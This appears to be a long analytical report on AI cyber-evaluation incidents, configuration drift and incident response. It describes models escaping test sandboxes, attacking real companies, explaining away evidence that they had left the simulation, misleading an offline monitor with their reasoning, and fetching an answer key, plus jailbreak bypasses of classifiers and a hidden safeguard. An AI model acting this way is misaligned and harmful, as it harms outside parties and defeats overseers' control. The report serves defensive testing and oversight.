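The testers had disabled classifiers in every case with published details. But classifiers were also off in the great majority of runs, where nothing went wrong. Their absence explains why nothing stopped the attacks once they began, but not why the models chose real targets.

Network access made harm outside the tests possible, and Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the faults differed: Irregular left its environment open by mistake, the AI Security Institute opened its environment deliberately, and OpenAI's models got past the restrictions on its network. Checking a setting would have fixed Irregular's fault, but OpenAI needed stronger barriers.

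Unclear or impossible tasks made models more likely to try to leave the test environment. In Anthropic's four incidents, no prompt specified which systems were in scope. The AI Security Institute named the networks that agents could attack and several systems they weren't allowed to, but it didn't explain what they could use the internet for. Some of its prompts also led the agent to think the task couldn't be solved within the rules.

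In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These apparently impossible tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Anthropic replayed the research model's incident from the moment its target disappeared. When the model was given a way to report a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns in every replay.

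#### What the models got wrong

In its assessment, Anthropic identifies two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic studied both by replaying parts of the first three incidents with small changes.

Mythos 5 had the worst case of biased reasoning. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged this in its written reasoning about 1% of the time. Hints that the internet was real made it mention the possibility more often, but barely changed what it did. Telling the model outright that it had reached the public internet stopped the original attack in every replay, although in 22% of them it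 looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The research model seemed the most reassuring in July because it recognized a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behavior in the original run may have been luck.

Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and those actions were mostly read-only. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. For this model, the fix is to state what it has permission to attack, while Mythos 5 also needed to be told plainly that it had left the simulation.

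These replays are limited because they start partway through a transcript in which the model is already on a bad path, and because Anthropic relied heavily on other models to grade them. But the differences between conditions are large enough that I doubt grading errors explain them.

Part of the problem with Mythos 5 stems from a training choice. Anthropic trained one version on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle, and another version without those tasks. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

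In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Because the models said this and the simulation is designed to provoke bad behavior, 33% is not an estimate of the chance of a real incident, but it is still far too high to leave containment to the model.

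### Would normal safeguards have prevented this?

Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behavior. It later tested this claim on its first three incidents.

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before they run | Would have denied 55% of actions | 66% | 7% |
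| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% | Flagged it, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The first row supports Anthropic's claim, but not in a way that helps testers. The classifiers from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions for the exercise, so they would have prevented the incidents by blocking the test itself. When Anthropic ran the classifiers on the models' actions alone, each one flagged over 40% of turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. These classifiers can't distinguish an authorized attack on a simulated machine from an unauthorized attack on a real company.

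The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Anthropic's new live monitors, built to detect sandbox escapes, reliably caught the behavior in all three incidents.

OpenAI's experiments, which it calls preliminary, are more useful for designing tests. Models were more than 100 times less likely to attack out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with a production system prompt and the surrounding product software. OpenAI's technical report attributes this result to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to Codex's in another, so the configuration is unclear. OpenAI also found that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers and automatic review would have caught most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

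If the system prompt accounts for much of that drop, testers could turn the classifiers off and keep the instructions about staying within bounds. OpenAI doesn't report whether those instructions also lower the capability score, so testers would need to check.

Nobody has published a comparable replay of the AI Security Institute's test. The public classifiers would very likely have stopped those sessions early, since the task was to attack a network. The claim can't be tested in Meta's case until somebody publishes which safeguards were running.

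The claim also covers only general-access configurations. Members of Project Glasswing were already using Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, for professional security work. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but penetration testers do give that instruction. Glasswing members may have supervised the model more closely than a test that ran unattended for 10 to 34 hours. They still needed their own network limits, because Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that would have stopped the behavior.

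### OpenAI's autumn pause

Over the summer, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring during the pause, and kept its largest planned run on hold afterwards.

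Then another research model gained limited internet access, so the changes made after July were either unfinished or insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Stopping all of this work was expensive, but it avoided repeating the error of early July, when OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package server.

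During the pause, on September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now, because each new level of ability can bring behavior nobody has seen before.

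*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the next change on October 23. OpenAI had built offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. The attacks exposed escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. Agents had done all three in July. It is worrying that these weaknesses remained after hardening, but far better that OpenAI found them in a deliberate test.

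*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, makes these practices part of a wider process. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, because a barrier that holds against one model may not hold against the next. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review covers models that would never reach a release review, such as the research prototype that did most of the damage in July.

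OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but detecting a problem and deciding to stop have been much slower. In July, eight days passed between the agents breaking into Hugging Face and the alert that led to their discovery, and in June nobody gave the order to halt.

Working offline also makes some cyber tests less realistic. Irregular argues that these tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. The AI Security Institute's approach of permitting specific connections and watching them live seems right for tests that can't do without internet access. For the rest, an offline copy of the necessary tools and websites is safer.

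### Checks before turning safeguards off

Irregular puts the rate of incidents below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and says they usually occur after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first search found 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At those rates, a trial of a few hundred runs would almost certainly show no incidents, so testers have to check the conditions directly.

1. Try to reach the internet from every machine the model can use. Anthropic and Irregular both assumed that somebody had closed the connection.
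2. Have a model at least as capable as the one under test attack the containment, including shared services such as package servers. OpenAI's models escaped through one of these.
3. If the test needs the internet, permit only particular sites and actions. The AI Security Institute wanted agents to download tools, but open access also let them create accounts and contact strangers. Even a short list needs care. ComplexDiscovery describes a separate test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 could reach GitHub for package maintenance and used it to fetch the answer key.
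4. Search for every fictional company name and web address shortly before the run. A name that Irregular had already checked led Opus 4.7 to a real company.
5. Specify what the model may attack and how it may use the network, and repeat this during long runs. When a reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but a reminder three turns earlier worked in only 40%.
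6. Confirm that each task has a solution within the rules and that the quit command works. ExploitGym's unsolved tasks and the early Opus 4.6's failed attempts to give up are the reasons for this check.
7. Watch the run live with a monitor that also judges actions without the model's explanations. Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor.
8. Name the person who can stop the test, and make stopping the default when an alert is unresolved. OpenAI's responders had found the right run on June 27 and let it continue.
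9. Agree with any contractor on who checks the network, who keeps the transcripts and how soon each side reports a problem. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and the AI Security Institute told OpenAI about GPT‑5.6 Sol's actions six days after finding the incident.

I would finish all of the first three checks before starting a safeguards-off cyber test, because the others depend on people or models behaving as expected. Testing at the invented bank is less risky because the developer's classifiers stay on when the testers remove the bank's own guardrail. The testers should still confirm that their copied chat tools can't reach the live systems and that the made-up customers' email addresses don't belong to anyone.

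## Detecting configuration drift

A tester can confirm every setting in the morning and be wrong about one of them by the evening, because the developer, the cloud platform and the company's own staff can all change something in between. Configuration drift has taken at least four forms in documented cases, which differ in who made the change and where somebody could have seen it. (An endpoint, in the table below, is any route by which requests reach a model, such as an app, a developer interface or a cloud platform.)

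| Form of drift | Documented case | Where the change would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An edit nobody approved | Grok's instructions, 2025 | In the running system prompt, if somebody compares it with the approved one |
| An approved change that reaches only some endpoints | Claude's serving faults, August and September 2025 | In differences between servers or platforms |
| A provider's change beneath the customer's settings | Fable 5's safeguard on AI development, June 2026 | In the provider's notices and sometimes in the answers |
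| A new model inside an unchanged configuration | GPT‑4o, April 2025 | In the model's version, if the provider gives one, and in the answers |

### Edits nobody approved

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as why companies find it hard to replace their software. xAI said in a statement, reprinted by VentureBeat, that the edit bypassed its review process. The Decoder reports that xAI had blamed a similar edit in February on a former OpenAI employee.

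xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub so that the public could check each change.

These measures didn't prevent a worse failure in July. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an xAI update to code that feeds into the bot restored instructions the company had retired. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI ran experiments on the instructions to find the cause and blamed three lines, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

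Nobody had approved the return of those instructions, though somebody had presumably approved the July code update that brought them back. A review of prompt edits could easily have missed the problem because the change was in code elsewhere. Comparing the approved prompt with the text the model received would have caught it.

The published prompts didn't help outsiders either. On July 10, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) read them and guessed which lines were responsible. xAI then blamed different lines, which had never appeared in the published versions. Willison noted that xAI updated its public record by hand and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically. A company's internal record can also miss changes if someone has to remember to update it.

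Willison also quoted another developer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a system prompt change could make other companies' models behave this way. If Bicking is right, prompt drift is most dangerous for a model with weak safety training, because little else prevents it from following a bad instruction.

### Changes that reach only some endpoints

When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. He said he couldn't see anywhere drift could happen (quoted in Willison, 2024).

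By August 2025, Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware and offering it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Three separate faults then lowered the quality of its answers over about a month. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces one of them to routing. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

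Customers' exposure depended on where they used the model. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Bedrock, the fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

The fix also reached platforms at different times. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 but didn't finish on Vertex AI until September 16 or on Bedrock until September 18, according to a timeline from FAUN.dev. A status notice that Willison (2025) quoted on September 9 gave September 4 as the end of the fault. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on September 17. The fault was rare enough on Bedrock that the delay probably hurt few people there, but a tester who compared platforms in mid-September might have relied on a notice that was wrong for one of them.

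Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints hard to connect. The faults lowered response quality, and Anthropic didn't report that any safeguard had weakened. But a routing error could also send requests to servers with an older system prompt or a different classifier.

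Something similar happened in spring 2026 with changes that Anthropic had made on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three of them:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting to make it respond faster.
- On March 26, it tried to clear old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug kept clearing it on every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful.
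- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter.

The three changes did not affect the API and reached different users on different dates, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks without finding a problem. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines to measure their effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the new line on April 20.

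Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the idle-session bug, partly because of an experiment that ran only on internal servers. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. It also tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and it gradually releases changes that might reduce quality. Other companies could easily have more of their staff use the public build too, which would help because staff who use a special build can't notice drift in the public one.

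### A provider's change beneath the customer's settings

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with a safeguard that users couldn't see. When Anthropic's system detected a request about developing frontier language models, such as how to build training infrastructure, it made the answer less useful. It could do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or applying a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the original system card text that Willison (2026) preserved.

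Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Researchers found it within hours, and many were furious. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's reversal and apology the next day. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model, and the API returns a reason for the refusal.

On June 11, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation for the original design. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. An invisible one could be narrower, which let the company launch sooner with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that users might now see more false positives. That is a real drawback, but customers can at least count visible blocks and complain about them.

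Suppose a company built a research tool on Fable 5 at launch. That week, its flagged requests would have returned weakened answers. A week later, the same requests would have returned refusals or answers from Opus, even though the company hadn't changed any settings. Its engineers could have noticed the new refusals, but they would have had little chance of detecting the original safeguard. Because it affected only 0.03% of traffic, they would have needed about 10,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer, and that answer would probably have looked like an ordinary weak one.

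Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a hidden change of this kind is much easier to conceal than a change to a model's training goals. A company can switch it on and off quickly and apply it to a small group or even one person. Forethought wants developers to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions and to publish a "system spec" covering the model and everything around it. It concedes that such pledges offer only weak protection until third parties can verify them. They would at least give employees a clear standard for reporting violations.

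Customers also need to keep copies of what the provider publishes. On June 11, Anthropic replaced the system card's description of the hidden safeguard and noted the change in the changelog. On June 25, it corrected the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low". Anyone who now wants to know exactly how Fable 5 worked on launch day has to find an old copy or rely on someone like Willison.

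A provider can also loosen a safeguard. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports the August change that cut biology blocks by about 85%. Most customers probably welcomed it, but a company that had relied on those blocks in its risk assessment was left with less protection than it had approved.

### The same settings around a different model

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT. The model's name and users' custom instructions stayed the same, but the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

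OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update had passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours. In under a week, a user could have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with a corrected prompt and then the old one again,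 all called GPT‑4o.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

A company can reduce this risk by specifying an exact, dated version of the model where the provider offers one. Repeating a fixed set of dangerous requests might not have revealed this change, because the model could have kept refusing them while flattering users. The test set also needs conversations in which the right answer is to disagree with the user.

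### Endpoints that differ by design

Some differences between endpoints are intentional, and a monitoring system has to account for them. GPT‑6.1 Terra, for example, can run with Daybreak Red on OpenAI's Responses API but not on Chat Completions. If a company sent the same security question to both and expected matching answers, it would get false alarms. Each endpoint therefore needs its own baseline, a recorded and approved configuration that the company compares later ones with.

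A small change of model can also alter the safeguards. OpenAI says in its troubleshooting guide that approved Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna, while Astra keeps its standard safeguards. If a program already requests Blue access, a developer who switches it from Astra to Sol to save money would therefore also loosen its cyber safeguards.

Changes to a project setting can also take up to about 15 minutes to spread, and changes to a workspace role up to about 10. After a planned change, a monitor could wait 20 minutes before treating an old setting as a fault. OpenAI warns that some existing organization-level access may continue while it moves customers to project settings. A company that limits Daybreak to one project should therefore test another project to confirm that access has ended there.

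Fable 5's fallback also differs by endpoint. API customers have to request it, but Anthropic's June system card describes some interfaces, besides the consumer apps, where it is automatic and customers can't configure it. Those interfaces record the switch as an event in the session. A monitor that counts only refusals would show a large difference between them and the API, even if the classifiers were identical.

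### A drift check for the bank

The invented bank could build a drift check for its customer chat from the approved configuration it already has. The check needs a baseline for each layer and a way to compare the live system with those baselines.

| Layer | What the bank records | How it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Full text and a fingerprint | Fingerprints the text in live requests |
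| Guardrail | Chat, version 7, and the account that enforces it | Reads the live settings |
| Model | Exact version, platform and region | Reads the version in each response, where the provider includes it |
| Tools | Each tool and its permissions | Reads the live application's permissions |
| Request parameters | Every value, including defaults | Inspects a sample of live requests |
| Provider's classifiers and terms | Date, saved documents, results of test prompts | Replays the prompts and checks for notices |

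A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The bank should compute it from the prompt the application sends rather than the copy in its files, because an update elsewhere could add an old instruction while that copy stays correct, as happened to Grok. The bank should also compare fingerprints in every region and on every endpoint, since a check on one server wouldn't have found Anthropic's routing fault on another.

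Comparing settings takes little compute, so the bank can do it every hour. If the live prompt doesn't match the approved one and nobody has a record of an approved change, the configuration has drifted. An automatic alert should go to a named person straight away.

Checking settings can't reveal that a classifier has been retrained or that a model has changed but kept its name. To detect these changes, the bank has to replay a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts and compare the answers with those it saved at approval. As in a paired test, it should record which model answered and which layer blocked, and it should use an account that the provider has registered for testing.

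If another AI model grades the answers, that model can drift too. The bank can check for this by having it regrade some of the original answers, since different scores would mean the grader has changed.

The bank can also look for drift in ordinary traffic without paying for extra requests. It could track the share of requests that trigger a block or fallback. If that share rises suddenly on a day when customers asked about the usual things, the bank should replay its test prompts. A rise alone isn't enough to establish drift, because a news story or a new fraud could also change what customers ask.

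### What NIST's guidance adds

Organizations had to control the configurations of ordinary computer systems long before they used language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out a method in its *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011). The guide divides the work into planning, setting up secure configurations, controlling changes and monitoring.

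NIST treats a baseline as a formal agreement. Someone has to review and approve it, and after that people may change it only through an agreed process. A team that only saves its current settings has a baseline in the everyday sense, but those settings may already be wrong.

The guide also asks organizations to analyze how a change could affect security before they make it, and to check afterwards that the safeguards still work. Both steps would have suited the July update to Grok, in which a code change introduced new instructions as a side effect. NIST's catalog of security controls adds limits on who can make changes, and saved copies of earlier configurations that an organization can restore. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but somebody could still change the prompt without going through it. An access limit enforced by software would have been much harder to bypass.

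Under NIST's approach, an organization documents exceptions to its standard configuration. If the fraud team needs a looser filter, for example, the organization records the deviation, the reason and the approval. Whoever investigates an alert can then tell an approved exception from a mistake.

The guidance works best for parts that an organization can inspect and control. It helps less with a provider's hidden classifier or with a model whose behavior changes in ways that no setting describes. xAI would probably have caught both Grok failures if it had followed NIST's method strictly. OpenAI did analyze its GPT‑4o update before release but missed the problem because no test measured it.

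### How many prompts a replay needs

When safeguards work well, failures are rare, and small samples contain too few of them to show a change. Suppose the bank's chat fails on 0.47% of harmful prompts, the rate Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, and the bank wants to know if that rate doubles to 0.94%. The usual approximate formula for the number of prompts in each of two samples is:

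n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old failure rate, 0.0047, and p₂ is the new one, 0.0094. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level). Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power).

The first part of the formula is 7.85, the part in square brackets is 0.01399, and the squared difference is 0.0000221. The result is about 4,970, so the bank needs roughly 5,000 prompts in the baseline sample and 5,000 in the new one.

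| Prompts in each sample | Expected failures, before and after doubling | Chance of detecting the doubling | Failure rate the test would detect with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 2 and 5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 5 and 9 | 24% | 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 9 and 19 | 43% | 1.3% |
| 5,000 | 24 and 47 | 80% | 0.94% |

With 1,000 prompts, the bank would miss a doubling of the failure rate about three times in four. The figures for the smaller samples are approximate and probably a little optimistic, because the formula is less accurate with so few failures. For any low failure rate, detecting a doubling takes roughly enough prompts to produce 24 failures at the old rate.

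A small sample is enough to catch a large fault. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful requests. If the bank's chat lost its system prompt and got worse by as much, 200 test prompts would produce around 11 failures instead of 1. The bank could run 200 test prompts every day and raise an alarm at five or more failures. Chance alone would set off the alarm about once a year, while a missing system prompt would set it off around 98% of the time.

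The bank could then run the full 5,000 once a month to look for smaller changes. Running them daily and testing at the 5% significance level would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and people would soon ignore the alarms. Repeating the run after each alarm, before anyone investigates, would remove most of the false ones.

The bank can use fewer prompts if it measures its baseline once with a very large sample. Each later check then needs only about 2,100. Replaying the same prompts also reduces the number needed, because a prompt that was always hard doesn't add noise to the comparison. In the best case, where every prompt that failed before fails again, about 1,700 are enough.

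The bank could also choose harder prompts. If it picks ones that fail 5% of the time, it needs only about 430 in each sample to detect a rise to 10%. The result would no longer estimate how often a typical harmful request succeeds, but a drift check only needs to detect a change.

Over-refusal should be tested the same way. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless test requests on claude.ai, so detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 6,900 harmless prompts in each sample. Real traffic may be a better source. If classifiers flag 5% of requests, a service with about 8,200 requests a day could detect a rise to 6% by comparing two days.

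### Checks by outside auditors

Customers can test only the endpoints they can reach, and a developer could miss or conceal drift in its own systems. Outside audits could help with both problems. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the voluntary White House accord that companies signed in September. Auditors hired by the December deadline may therefore start work before the minimum standards are set.

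An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first US state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An annual audit could easily miss drift if the auditor only checks the settings on the day of the audit. The July fault in Grok lasted 16 hours, so an inspection at a random moment that year would have had about a 1 in 550 chance of finding it. Auditors should ask for a complete log of configuration changes and compare the settings on a sample of past dates with those the developer had approved. They should also ask for a list of every safeguard that can alter an answer without telling the user, because an outside replay is unlikely to find one that affects 0.03% of traffic.

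## Changing configurations during an incident

During an incident, a developer deliberately changes a model's configuration, often before people agree on how serious the problem is. The developer may have only hours to choose between a small fix and suspending the model for all users. The best-documented case is Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

### From launch to return

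Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Before the launch, outside researchers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock help with a wide range of harmful tasks. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Within days of the release, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

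On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that day. Its other models stayed available, so a company that had moved to Fable that week could go back to Opus 4.8.

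Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend and spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also trained the replacement classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic expected any information that got through to lack the detail an attacker would need.

That figure describes one known technique and is weak evidence about the next one somebody finds. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, but Anthropic didn't publish how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false alarms. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards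 were already that good, the new classifier may have done more to settle the dispute than to improve security.

The models came back in stages.

| Date | What returned |
| --- | --- |
| June 26 | The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifted the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platform and apps |
| After July 1 | AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, "as quickly as possible"; more Mythos 5 partners, in coordination with the government |

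Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, confirms that access to Fable 5 began returning on July 1. The model had been available to the public for three days, then unavailable for 19.

### How serious the bypass was

A senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which drew on Politico's reporting. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic argued on the calls that other available models could easily do the same, but officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

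Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns. Another official told Politico that the government had turned to the controls only as "a last resort", after spending hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeated the remark. People close to Anthropic dispute this account of the calls.

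Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing unique to its strongest models. It tested the finding on less capable models, and Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if it became the general standard, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

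On the public evidence, I think Anthropic was right about the severity. It named the models it had tested, so others could check, while the government hasn't published its evidence. The NSA's verification, if the report is accurate, shows that the bypass worked but not that it gave attackers anything new. Both sides could have been right about the facts they stressed.

The officials still had some grounds for doubt. Anthropic's June 12 statement described only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and the company did not write until June 30 that the model had also produced code to exploit one of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. An official who knew this might reasonably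 have worried about what would come next.

The UK institute had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT‑5.5 in April, within six hours, but the government didn't impose export controls on that model. The cases aren't equivalent, because GPT‑5.5 was less capable and OpenAI may have fixed the problem quickly. Still, the different responses suggest the government had no settled threshold for acting.

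The government may have had a second reason for the controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported, based on one unnamed source, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. If the report is correct, a better classifier on Fable could have addressed only part of the government's concern, since Mythos 5 ran without Fable's cyber safeguards.

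### Loosening the safeguards again

Anthropic published no end date for the tightened classifier but promised to keep refining it. The tightening had taken two and a half weeks. Claude Code users waited another two months for the main relief, which came on September 1 with Fable 5.1's less intrusive cyber safeguards.

Fable 5.1's looser rule on searching source code also changed what counts as a breach. Much of the Amazon report concerned finding vulnerabilities. That type of help contributed to a worldwide suspension in June, but by autumn it was partly available to the public. The June response may still have been right, because rival models improved after June and Anthropic learned more about its classifiers.

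Anthropic has also offered an alternative to its 30-day retention of customers' traffic. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Companies with confidential data will welcome it, but investigators in the next incident may have fewer old conversations to search for earlier uses of the same bypass.

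### Five responses, from narrowest to widest

A developer facing a new jailbreak has several options short of withdrawing the model. The speeds and drawbacks below come from documented cases where they exist, and the rest are my estimates.

| Response | Speed | Harm to legitimate users | Ease of reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block one pattern | Days to weeks if it needs a retrained classifier | Small if the block is precise | Easy, by restoring the old classifier |
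| Widen the safety margin | Probably hours | Moderate, for everyone working near the topic | Easy, but also easy to put off |
| Route to another model | Probably hours if fallback already exists | Weaker answers, or refusals where a customer hasn't set up fallback | Easy |
| Suspend one group's access | Minutes to hours if the developer knows who is in it | Severe for that group only | Slow if members have to prove their identity again |
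| Withdraw the model | Hours | Severe for everyone | Slow; 19 days for Fable 5 |

Blocking one specific pattern often takes the longest to prepare, so a developer can widen the margin first and narrow it when the block is ready. A quick, crude change is much easier to justify if a better one is already on the way. OpenAI did something similar with the sycophantic GPT‑4o, changing the system prompt first and then restoring the old model.

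Routing requests to another model helps only if that model can't do the dangerous thing. It would have achieved little in June, because Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback, could already do what the Amazon report described. If a jailbreak had unlocked something only Fable could do, sending all cyber requests to Opus 4.8 for a week would have been a strong response, and most users would hardly have noticed.

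A developer can suspend one group only if it can identify the group's members, which Anthropic couldn't do in June. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality. Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people to prepare for a rare order seems excessive to me, but it's reasonable to ask the few thousand organizations with permissive access for them in advance.

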